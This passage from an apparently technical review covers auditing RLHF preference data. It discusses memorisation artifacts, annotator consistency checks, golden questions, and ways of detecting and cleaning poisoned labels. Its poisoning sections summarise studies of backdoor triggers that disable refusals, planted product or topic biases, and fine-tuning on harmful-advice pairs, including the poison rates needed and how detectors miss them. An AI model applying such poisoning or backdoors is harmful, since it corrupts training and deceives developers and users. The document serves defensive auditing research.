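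In PRISM, high-scoring pairs often have a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word. Pairs in which the annotator preferred a refusal also tend to need memorising, while the models generalise easily to pairs in which the annotator preferred the compliant response. The models therefore learn "longer is better" and "compliance is better" by default, and many of the high-scoring pairs are exceptions that they learn one at a time.

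The way the dataset was built also leaves artifacts. PRISM's responses come from 21 models, and the reward model can recognise them by their style. Its predictions for held-out pairs were much worse when a usually popular model lost the comparison. The pharmacy's slogan would similarly identify the model that wrote the answer.

In Community Alignment, reward models predicted preferences on held-out pairs less accurately for annotators with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between them and other annotators in English proficiency or choice of topics, and conclude that the reward models memorised something about that round.

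A large gap between annotators' ratings of the two responses in a pair was another strong marker of memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since an ideal model would generalise to the easy pairs and memorise the hard ones. In PRISM, the training may explain part of the effect, because the loss function included the size of the rating difference. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where training did not use such ratings directly.

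These results complicate using reward gaps to find wrong labels. A pair that held-out models get wrong has a negative gap, so a filter based on this gap would delete the pair or reverse its label. If the pair is one of the few in which a short answer rightly won, the filter removes evidence against the length artifact, and the next reward model will favour long answers even more. An auditor could check for this by comparing the word counts of chosen and rejected responses among the flagged pairs before deleting anything.

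The memorisation scores are noisy because each pair was held out only five times. The features that Verhoeven and colleagues tested, including metadata about annotators, explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. These are associations, so they don't prove that a reward model uses any particular feature. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

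### Checking annotators with known answers

Annotators introduce other artifacts. A tired annotator may pick whichever response looks longer, or always click the one on the left. The usual safeguard is to mix in golden questions, which are items with known answers.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a golden question needs a clear answer and has to look like any other question. If people would split evenly on the answer, a wrong response can't be used to judge effort. Annotators who can recognise the question can try hard only on that one, so the second condition rules out the common survey trick of inserting an item that reads "Please select the first option".

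They choose golden questions with a reward model, taking the pairs whose predicted probability is farthest from one half. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched over 90% of the human labels in the most certain tenth of pairs. They then tested both these questions and explicit instructions on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Annotators who answered every golden question correctly were also more accurate on the ordinary pairs than those who missed one. This difference was larger for the reward-model questions than for the explicit instructions.

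Choosing questions this way could reinforce an artifact. If the reward model is most certain when one answer is much longer, the golden questions will reward annotators who choose by length and penalise those who notice that the long answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts screen the candidates, and an auditor should treat that step as essential. The experts could also make sure the shorter answer is right in about half of the questions.

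### Asking the same question twice

Comparing an annotator with an expert works badly when reasonable people disagree. If 70% of careful people would choose response A, two careful people agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). If one of them guesses at random on a fifth of the pairs, agreement drops to 56.4%. An auditor who only counted agreements would need about 10,000 comparisons to tell the annotator who sometimes guesses from a careful one, with a 5% risk of error either way.

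Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the problem persists even under generous assumptions. They calculated the smallest possible error for an inspector who knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response. This inspector would still need 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, but far fewer on Skywork, where most choices are clearer.

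Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice and count how often they repeat their choice. If an annotator pays attention to a share $\eta$ of the pairs, and careful people change their minds with probability $\delta/2$, the probability of the same answer both times is

$$\frac12+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\delta=0.1$, a fully careful annotator repeats 95% of choices, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats 86%. About 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two apart with the same risk of error. The check requires no expert time, and an annotator with unusual tastes is as likely to pass it as anyone else.

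However, the model assumes that careless people guess at random, so someone who always clicks the left-hand response appears careful because they repeat every choice. Swapping the two responses the second time catches this annotator, but not one who always picks the longer response, since that rule gives the same answer in either order. To catch the second kind, the auditor has to fit the length regression to each annotator's labels separately.

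### How consistent are annotators?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect a settled preference. They searched PRISM for pairs of ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical content. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

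They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Among prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The 17% figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, which one researcher judged to be equivalent.

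Unstable ratings don't always produce unstable preferences. If an annotator is in a generous mood and scores both responses 30 points higher, the chosen response stays the same. Preferences in a pairwise dataset may therefore be more stable than these ratings, and the repeated-pair check would measure how much more.

Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms annotator for inconsistency and simulated panels of five to see how inconsistency affects majority decisions. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. So the inconsistent ratings don't simply cancel out, and the developer's choice of which annotators to keep could make a safety dataset stricter or more permissive.

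In this experiment, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by sorting the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and comparing the variance of a person's ratings within a theme with the variance across random sets of that person's ratings. They did not compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. Prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a person whose ratings vary within a theme may not be rating inconsistently.

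Suppose five prompts about weapons range from a history question to a request for bomb instructions. One annotator rates them 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and another rates them 20, 60, 90, 40 and 80. The variances are 14 and 656. If a random set of either person's ratings has a variance of 600, dividing by 600 gives scores of 0.02 and 1.09. The second annotator looks far less consistent, but may only have been distinguishing between the prompts.

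This could also explain part of the 13-point difference. Someone who rates nearly everything in a theme close to 100 has little room to vary, so strict raters will tend to look consistent. The filter also split the annotators at the median and dropped half of them. Keeping only the inconsistent half changed 11 majorities, compared with 17 for the consistent half. It would help to know how many change when the annotators are split at random.

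### When a filter removes a minority

The main objection to such filters is that they may remove people for their opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three established methods of detecting careless annotators on subjective tasks, including measures of how well each person agrees with the others. Careless annotators often answered less randomly than careful ones, contrary to what these methods assume. Most distributed their answers much like good annotators, and those who could be reliably identified tended to give fixed answers. The filters risked removing people with minority opinions instead.

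The variance score in PluriHarms has the same weakness. An annotator who only glances at the topic, and enters 80 for every prompt about weapons and 30 for every prompt about privacy, has no variance within either theme and would pass as perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the score, so their filter probably doesn't exclude any demographic group. But the annotators it removes are more permissive on average, so the filtered data underrepresents permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting these annotators improves a reward model.

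In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Dropping annotators who disagree with the majority would affect this group most and make the preference for lists look nearly universal. These annotators could instead be shown some of the same pairs again, with the responses in the opposite order. If they choose the paragraphs both times, their labels belong in the dataset.

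## Detecting deliberately poisoned items

An annotator bribed by a drug company to promote its painkiller will pass the repeated-pair check by making the same choice both times. Honest mistakes fall on arbitrary pairs, and many cancel out. Someone who poisons a dataset chooses pairs for their effect, makes them all bias the reward model in the same direction, and may make sure each one looks ordinary.

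Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, measured how much the choice of pairs matters. They reversed 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF so that the trained language model would write longer answers. When they picked the pairs at random from those where the longer response had lost, the model wrote longer answers than a clean model on 57% of test prompts. When they selected the pairs for effect, it did so on 73%. The random reversals also raised the share of harmful answers more, from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for the selected ones, so a safety test would have been more likely to reveal the weaker attack.

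### How much poison is enough?

Estimates of the share of poisoned data an attack needs range from 0.3% to 5%, but the studies tested different effects. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to make a secret word switch off the model's refusals when added to any prompt. A word or feature used this way is called a trigger. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tried to make the reward model score a particular response above others. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model praise or criticise a subject such as Coca-Cola or refugees. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applied poisoning to image generators, for example to make them produce strawberries when asked for fruit.

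| Study | Share poisoned | Reward model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% | Accuracy with the trigger falls from 73% to 43% | Little effect below about 5% |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.3% | Target response beats nearly all others | 93% success with 1% poisoned |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues (SHP) | 1% | Prefers the poisoned reply in 90% of pairs, up from 65% | Praises four of six subjects in at least 95% of answers |
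| *The Alignment Illusion* | 2% | Prefers the target image in 88–100% of pairs | Target appears in up to 97% of images |

Poisoning a small share of the preference data can corrupt a reward model in all of these studies. Their results differ on whether the fault then carries over to the language model, partly because the attacks had different aims. Making a model answer any harmful request is harder than promoting one response. When Rando and Tramèr limited the attack to a single topic, poisoning 3% of the data was enough. The same share also worked when they trained the language model for two passes over the prompts instead of one.

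A smaller percentage can also mean more poisoned pairs. Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,100 pairs, while Baumgärtner and colleagues' 1% was 3,500, because SHP is much larger.

The language model must also sometimes produce the behaviour before a reward model can reinforce it. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning only the reward model would probably fail unless the clean language model already mentioned the subject in more than about 5% of its samples. *The Alignment Illusion* gives a similar explanation for its one failure. An image generator that never drew cats in a flat anime style before reinforcement learning did so in only 2% of images afterwards, although the reward model strongly preferred such images.

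Results for DPO vary too. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a harmful trigger. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with 10% of the pairs poisoned learned the planted preference on about 99% of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. *PoisonBench* tested 22 models and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and its effect. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

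An attacker who can only add pairs may be at a disadvantage. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), as showing that misleading the training this way may take many added pairs.

### A thousand pairs at the end of training

The most worrying recent result is that a small amount of poisoned data can corrupt a reward model that has already been trained on a large dataset. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two Skywork reward models trained on 26 million pairs and fine-tuned them on 1,000 more in which the chosen response gave harmful medical or financial advice. The original Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer in their test pairs. After fine-tuning, it did so in 86% to 97% of pairs from the seven fields that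 were not in the fine-tuning data.

The RewardBench 2 score of the model fine-tuned on harmful pairs fell only from 83.8% to about 79%, still higher than that of the other, unmodified reward model. A control model, fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs that favoured politeness, preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs, so most of the first model's shift toward harmful answers came from the content of the harmful pairs.

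Those 1,000 pairs are 0.004% of the model's total training data, but all of the data in its final training run. An auditor should therefore calculate the share of suspicious pairs separately for each stage of training. The auditor should also read small datasets used late in training more closely than their size suggests.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the answers, as in checking a sum, training uses no outside preference labels that someone could poison. The pharmacy has no such rule for deciding whether an explanation of side effects is clear.

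### Searching the text

A single odd trigger word is easy to find by counting. At the 0.5% level, Rando and Tramèr's trigger word ended 212 prompts, and a list of the most common last words would probably expose it. But a trigger can be ordinary. Wang and colleagues used questions containing "How". *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used anger in violent requests as the trigger, expressed in many different ways, so no single phrase would identify it.

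Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that neither anomaly filters nor clustering would easily find their poisoned replies, because these closely resemble the originals. They did not run such a detector, and some of their figures are evidence against this claim. On SHP, the word frequencies of poisoned and preferred replies differed about three times as much as those of preferred and rejected replies. Every poisoned pair also named the subject. In HH-RLHF, that meant 2,000 mentions of, say, Coca-Cola among about 46,000 pairs. The methods for finding artifacts would have a good chance of detecting this, even if each reply looked normal by itself.

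### Embedding outliers

Outlier detection relies on poisoned items lying away from the clean data. *The Alignment Illusion* tested this on image preferences and, unusually, reported detection rates at fixed false-positive rates. The poisoned images looked ordinary to people, but the reward model's image encoder gave them embeddings similar to those of the attacker's target. The table also includes two scores from a reward model trained only on clean pairs.

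| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, chosen image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, embedding difference | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation Forest, chosen image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Isolation Forest, embedding difference | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward for the chosen image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
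| Low reward gap | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

An AUC of 0.808 overstates the detector's usefulness because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half the dataset. At thresholds that flag few enough items for an auditor to review, the detector misses at least three quarters of the poisoned items. Even this result may be optimistic, because the poisoned images came from a different generator than the clean ones, and the detector may have picked up that difference. Isolation Forest, which looks for items that a few random splits can separate from the rest, did worse than chance because it tended to rate poisoned items as more typical than clean ones.

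These rates may not hold for text, because an attacker can change an image in ways people barely see but can't change a sentence without changing its words.

### Spectral signatures

A spectral detector looks for a group of items that together stretch the data in one direction. If $h_i$ is the representation of pair $i$, $\bar h$ the average, and $u$ the direction in which the dataset varies most, the score is

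$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)^\top u\big)^2$$

The auditor removes the pairs with the highest scores. This works only if the poison determines the direction $u$. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs lies $\delta$ standard deviations from the rest along a direction where sound pairs have a variance of 1. The poison then raises the variance along that direction by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$, which is only 0.045 for 0.5% poison at a distance of 3. If response length has a variance of 5, $u$ will align with length, and the detector will remove very long and very short answers. The poison would have to lie more than 28 standard deviations away to determine $u$ instead.

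Spectral signatures were more promising in classification, where the auditor can examine each class separately, than they are for preference pairs, which have no such classes. If 500 poisoned items in a dataset of 100,000 all carry the same one of 100 equally common labels, they make up a third of that class, and a distance of about 4 is enough.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on text preferences, representing each pair by its two responses' embeddings, with the preferred response always first. With 0.3% of the labels reversed, the attack remained almost fully effective after filtering. They measured only the attack's success, so the test doesn't give the filter's detection or false-alarm rate.

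### Clusters inside the model

Activation clustering was also developed for classification. It divides the model's internal activations for each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect. This assumes that the model processes poisoned items differently from clean items with the same label. Nobody appears to have published its detection and false-alarm rates for text preference pairs.

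*Alignment Tampering* (2026) sampled 512 responses to each prompt from a language model with a planted bias. When the prompt contained the trigger, the responses formed two clusters, one biased with high rewards and one unbiased with low rewards. Without the trigger, the clusters disappeared. To use this clustering, an auditor would therefore need to know the trigger already and have hundreds of responses to each prompt, while preference datasets usually have two.

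A change in a model's representations doesn't prove that the data was poisoned. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, harmful fine-tuning reduced the angle between the representations of sound and harmful responses from 27.6° to 3.5°. Fine-tuning on the harmless politeness pairs reduced it to about 4°, so a detector based on this angle would have flagged both.

### Disputed labels

The reward gap reveals poisoned labels that contradict the rest of the data. It can fail if the attacker reverses labels only on closely matched pairs, whose gaps are small, or if the model used for checking has already learned the attacker's rule. After training on data with 0.5% poison, Rando and Tramèr's reward models preferred the harmful answer in most test pairs with the trigger, so they would probably have scored many of the poisoned labels as correct.

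Two studies removed the pairs with the highest training loss, and so the most negative gaps. Wu and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many pairs as the attacker had altered, but this did not significantly weaken the attack on safety data. Wang and colleagues removed 5% of the data, which reduced the share of prompts with longer answers from 73% to 65%. But harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, probably because the filter also deleted valid pairs that taught the model about unusual dangers.

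### Influence scores

Influence functions can trace a failure only if it shows up in the validation pairs, and an attack triggered by a secret word would barely show up in pairs without that word. With 10% of the data poisoned, Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter reward model still scored 74% on ordinary test pairs, about the same as the clean model.

Influence is more promising once someone has seen the bad behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, which made them misbehave more widely, and compared the gradients of harmful outputs with those of the training examples. Gradient similarity separated insecure examples from closely matched secure ones better than chance. The training was supervised, though, and gradients from one model did not always work for another model's responses. For preference data, influence may be more useful for investigating an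 incident than for preventing one.

### Most flagged pairs will be sound

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms, because poisoned pairs are rare. If 0.5% of 100,000 pairs were poisoned, a detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound pairs would flag 400 poisoned pairs and 4,975 sound ones.

| | Poisoned | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
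| Not flagged | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |

Only about 7% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4% for half of them to be poisoned. The best detector from the image test catches 23.8% of poisoned items at the original false-alarm rate, so 2.3% of the pairs it flagged would be poisoned.

Deleting everything flagged would remove 5% of the sound pairs, perhaps including the pharmacy's few questions about children's doses. It would also leave 100 poisoned pairs, or 0.1% of the data. This is less than the shares in the studies above, but it may still be harmful. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned data can strengthen its effect, although it studied supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs.

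Having people review flagged pairs helps only if they can recognise poison. In *The Alignment Illusion*, three people judged each of 120 poisoned image pairs, and the majority found something odd in only one pair. In 92% of the pairs, the majority preferred the image the attacker wanted them to choose, so relabelling would have left most of the poison in the dataset.

A developer can also try to limit the damage without identifying the poison. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) presents versions of DPO for labels that an adversary has reversed to achieve a chosen goal, which is a harder problem than random noise. Wu and colleagues tested an older robust method, ALIBI. With 10% of the labels reversed in product recommendations, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting a product and 40% for demoting one. On the safety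 data, it didn't help even when only 0.3% of the labels were reversed.

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using separate sources for the reward model's training data and the data for the language model's first fine-tuning. In their tests, a clean reward model rarely picked the poisoned language model's promotional answers unless most of the candidates were promotional.

### Who supplied the pair?

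Records of where each pair came from can make a weak detector useful. Suppose 70 annotators each label an equal share of the 100,000 pairs, and one of them supplied all 500 poisoned ones. The detector that catches 80% would flag about 71 pairs from each honest annotator and 446 from the attacker. Even the detector that catches 23.8% would flag about 165 of the attacker's pairs. Honest annotators' counts will vary by more than chance, because they see different topics and have different tastes, but a count that high would still justify a closer look.

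The same records improve the reward-gap check by letting an auditor train a model without one supplier's pairs and then use it to score them. A random split puts poison in both halves of the dataset. Holding out all of an attacker's pairs prevents them from raising their own scores, though similar pairs from accomplices still could.

The number 70 comes from a real case. Wu and colleagues note that 70 people labeled their safety dataset, so four dishonest annotators could have altered nearly 6% of it. They recommend using many annotators, each labeling a small share, and taking a majority vote on every pair. Some developers have checked their annotators only lightly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's early project banned only a small number of people, for very poor work. Golden questions, which Liu and colleagues use to catch careless annotators, wouldn't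 catch someone who answers dishonestly only when the painkiller comes up.

Provenance checks fail when the poison doesn't come from a few identifiable people. An attacker with 500 accounts could submit one pair from each. If the attacker supplies the responses and honest people label them, a record of annotators will identify the wrong people. The pharmacy should therefore record who supplied each prompt and response as well as who labelled them.

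Labels can also be wrong even when the records are accurate. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a training platform that reverses labels on chosen topics after the developer has handed over the data. To check for this, the pharmacy could keep its own copy of the original labels and compare a random sample with what the training program receives. If 0.5% of the labels had changed, a sample of 600 pairs would include at least one changed label 95% of the time. Unlike a flag from an outlier detector, a single mismatch would prove that something had altered the data.

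## Whether audit results predict reward-model failure

A changed label proves that something altered the data, but it doesn't show whether the pharmacy's reward model will score answers any worse. The same is true of a negative reward gap, a high influence score or a lopsided count of slogans. These findings describe the dataset, but a developer deciding whether to pay for repairs needs to know what they imply about the model.

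### What a prediction would require

Suppose an auditor finds that answers ending in "Stay healthy!" win 80% of the time when only one response has the slogan. The auditor can then predict that a reward model trained on these pairs will score an answer higher when the slogan is added. For a fair test, the auditor has to record the audit score and the threshold for concern before the final reward model is trained. The developer then trains on the unchanged data. Finally, someone measures the failure on pairs not used in the audit, such as 200 new answers, each with and without the slogan.

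An auditor who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make almost any score look useful. If the auditor uses the same reward model to flag the pairs and to evaluate the outcome, the two steps may agree only because the model makes the same errors in both.

The evidence so far meets some of these conditions. Pruning by influence scores gave gains too small to distinguish from chance, and connectivity has been compared with accuracy on only four real datasets. The size of an imbalance between chosen and rejected responses did not predict which biases reward models would exaggerate. Reversing LMArena's votes against refusals sharply changed the reward model's safety score, but the researchers already knew which fault they were repairing.

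If an audit score had a true correlation of 0.6 with later reward-model accuracy across datasets, researchers would need about 20 datasets for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

### Adding errors on purpose

The simplest experiment is to damage the labels by a known amount. Shen and colleagues reversed a random share of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models based on four language models. Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed until they had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept with 30% reversed. (LMSYS is a collection of Chatbot Arena votes.)

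| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages overstate how well the reward models held up, because guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, guessing would retain 71% of it. Llama 2's 78.9% on HH-RLHF would then mean an accuracy of 55%, so the reversals would have removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

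In the later experiments on collaborative training, the accuracy of ordinary reward models on HH-RLHF also fell slowly at first and then faster. Their RewardBench scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark could have missed the decline.

Random reversals weaken the pattern in the labels without changing its direction. If people prefer a response with probability $q$, and someone reverses a random share $p$ of the labels, the response wins in the data with probability

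$$q'=\tfrac12+(1-2p)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

With $p=0.3$, a 90% preference becomes 66%. This is still above 50%, so a reward model with enough data will rank the two responses correctly. Accuracy depends only on the ranking.

Confidence drops much earlier. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels reversed, so a lower calibration error doesn't mean better labels.

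The loss of confidence matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward gap as well as its sign. With 30% of labels reversed, no response can win more than 70% of the time, which limits the learned gap to 0.85. A true gap of 5 shrinks to 0.83, and the ibuprofen pair's true gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.31. The reward model still ranks both pairs correctly, but the larger gap is now less than three times the smaller one, down from about six times.

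Random reversals also make each pair less informative. At $p=0.3$ they shrink the signal to 0.4 of its original size, so when preferences are weak it takes about $1/0.4^2\approx6$ times as many pairs to learn as much. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. A sixfold reduction is about 2.6 halvings, which should lower accuracy by 6% to 12%. This roughly agrees with the actual losses on that dataset, which were 6% to 15%.

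Shen and colleagues recommend that new datasets report their noise tolerance, but it is unclear whether developers could use it as an audit score. As noise was added, confidence fell fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS. They suspect that HH-RLHF had more wrong labels to begin with, but a dataset with many close calls would show the same pattern. Every model also kept at least 92% of its accuracy on LMSYS, so a rapid loss of confidence did not predict a large loss of accuracy.

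The results depended on the base model as well as the data. On HH-RLHF, the chat version of Llama 2 kept 92.7% of its accuracy, while the plain version kept 78.9%. The chat version had already trained on part of HH-RLHF, which may be why it lost less. A score computed from the dataset alone would be the same for both models, so it could not have predicted both results.

### When the errors have a pattern

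The formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a reversed label. When mistakes cluster instead, as they did among the hurried annotators who kept choosing the longer answer, they can reverse a preference outright.

Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's 10,000 pairs concern drug interactions, and a confused annotator has reversed all 100, for an overall error rate of 1%. If the reward model learns the wrong preference only on that topic, its accuracy on a test set with the same mix of questions can fall by only about one point. But it will tend to prefer the dangerous answer whenever a customer asks about an interaction. If the 100 reversals were spread randomly across the dataset, they would affect about one interaction pair.

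In Rando and Tramèr's poisoning experiments, the reward model lost more accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 0.5% poison than most models in the table lost from 30% random noise. Random reversal is therefore close to the best case for a given error rate. Researchers could test more realistic errors by reversing labels according to a rule, such as always favouring the longer response, or by corrupting all of one annotator's labels.

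### Cleaning the data and training again

Another approach is to remove suspected faults from a real dataset and see whether the resulting model improves. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduces PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Some methods use GPT-4o to score both responses. Others average the reward gap between the responses across eight models trained on the dataset itself, or take a vote among six public reward models. The rest use rules of thumb, such as keeping the prompts that cover the most topics.

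For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the chosen responses and then trained it on the pairs with DPO. A separate reward model scored the Llama model's answers to test prompts. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
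| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Own reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Own reward gap, reverse | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Keep 6,000 prompts with most topic tags | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

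Removing the pairs whose labels most of the committee disagreed with was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Across eight training algorithms on each dataset, it beat training on the uncleaned data in 30 of 32 cases. Across five base models, it did so in 15 of 20 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

Cleaning in general did much less well. Across the 13 methods and four datasets, it lowered the average score in 30 of 52 cases.

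The results for the two committee rules on PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to explain. The majority rule removes every pair that the unanimous rule removes, plus some others. Yet removing only the pairs whose labels all six models contradicted roughly halved the score, while the majority rule raised it by a third. Two other reward models also scored the unanimous version below the uncleaned one and the majority version above it, so the choice of scorer is not the cause.

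Unstable training is a possible explanation. Even with uncleaned data, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF ranged from 3.568 to 6.318 depending on the training algorithm. Yeh and Li's tables don't show how much scores vary across repeated runs, so it isn't clear how much of any difference comes from cleaning.

### What the scores measure

The scoring reward model wasn't on the committee, but it may share the committee's tastes. Yeh and Li picked the six members from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of that leaderboard's top 20 models were built on the same base model or on very similar training data. A dataset filtered to suit six such models may well produce answers that a seventh likes, whether or not people do. With a scorer called QRM, no method beat the uncleaned data on UltraFeedback. (Another QRM model sat on the committee.)

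Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o rated the cleaned model's answer at least as high as the uncleaned model's. They treat a rate above 50% as success, but ties count in the cleaned model's favour. If 30% of comparisons were ties, two identical models would each score 65%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored between 58% and 69%, although ten lowered the average reward.

Some methods also had an advantage because their settings were chosen using the results. For cleaning by reward gap, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and chose among these rates by the results. If deletion only added random variation, the best of the four rates would still beat the uncleaned data four times out of five. Across all four rates and four datasets, removal by reward gap raised the average reward in only six of 16 cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it helped only at 20%. The committee votes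 have no removal rate to choose, so their results are better evidence of what a developer could expect.

A higher score doesn't show that the deleted pairs were faulty, either. The method in the table's last row doesn't use responses or labels. On HH-RLHF, it kept 6,000 prompts from a training set of 160,800 pairs, and the model trained on them still did better than one trained on the full set. The prompts may have been unusually good, or this model may have done better with less DPO training. Yeh and Li could have separated these explanations by deleting the same number of pairs at random, but none of the 13 methods does this.

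PrefCleanBench acknowledges that nobody knows the true labels in these datasets, so it can't measure how many faults each method missed or how many sound pairs it deleted. It also doesn't test whether a reward model trained on the cleaned data would fail less often, because DPO trains the language model directly.

### Removing or reversing

PrefCleanBench tested five ways of flagging pairs, and compared removing the flagged pairs with reversing their labels. Removal gave a higher average reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that a majority of the committee had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to write product descriptions with no information about the products. Reversing the label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

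The noise formula gives a rough estimate of how accurate the flags need to be. If a fraction $f$ of the reversed labels are correct and the errors are random, each reversed pair provides about $(2f-1)^2$ as much information as a clean pair. Removing the flagged pairs instead provides no information from them but also adds no label errors.

Liu and colleagues measured $f$ by asking people to judge the reversed pairs. People agreed with 57% and 61% of the reversals when the filters were two older public reward models. A hundred such pairs are worth only two to five clean ones, and they may do more harm than good if the mistaken reversals follow a pattern. People agreed with 92% of the reversals from Liu and colleagues' own pair of filters, which makes a hundred of those pairs worth about 70 clean ones. Removal is therefore the safer default, and reversal is worthwhile when the filter is very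 accurate.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *RLTHF* that reversing suspect labels improved results on one of two datasets. They trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label with a negative gap, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summarisation dataset TL;DR. They then trained a language model with DPO on the original labels and another on the edited labels, and measured how often each model's answers beat those of the model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. Reversal raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF. On TL;DR the win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, which is within sampling error for 4,000 test prompts.

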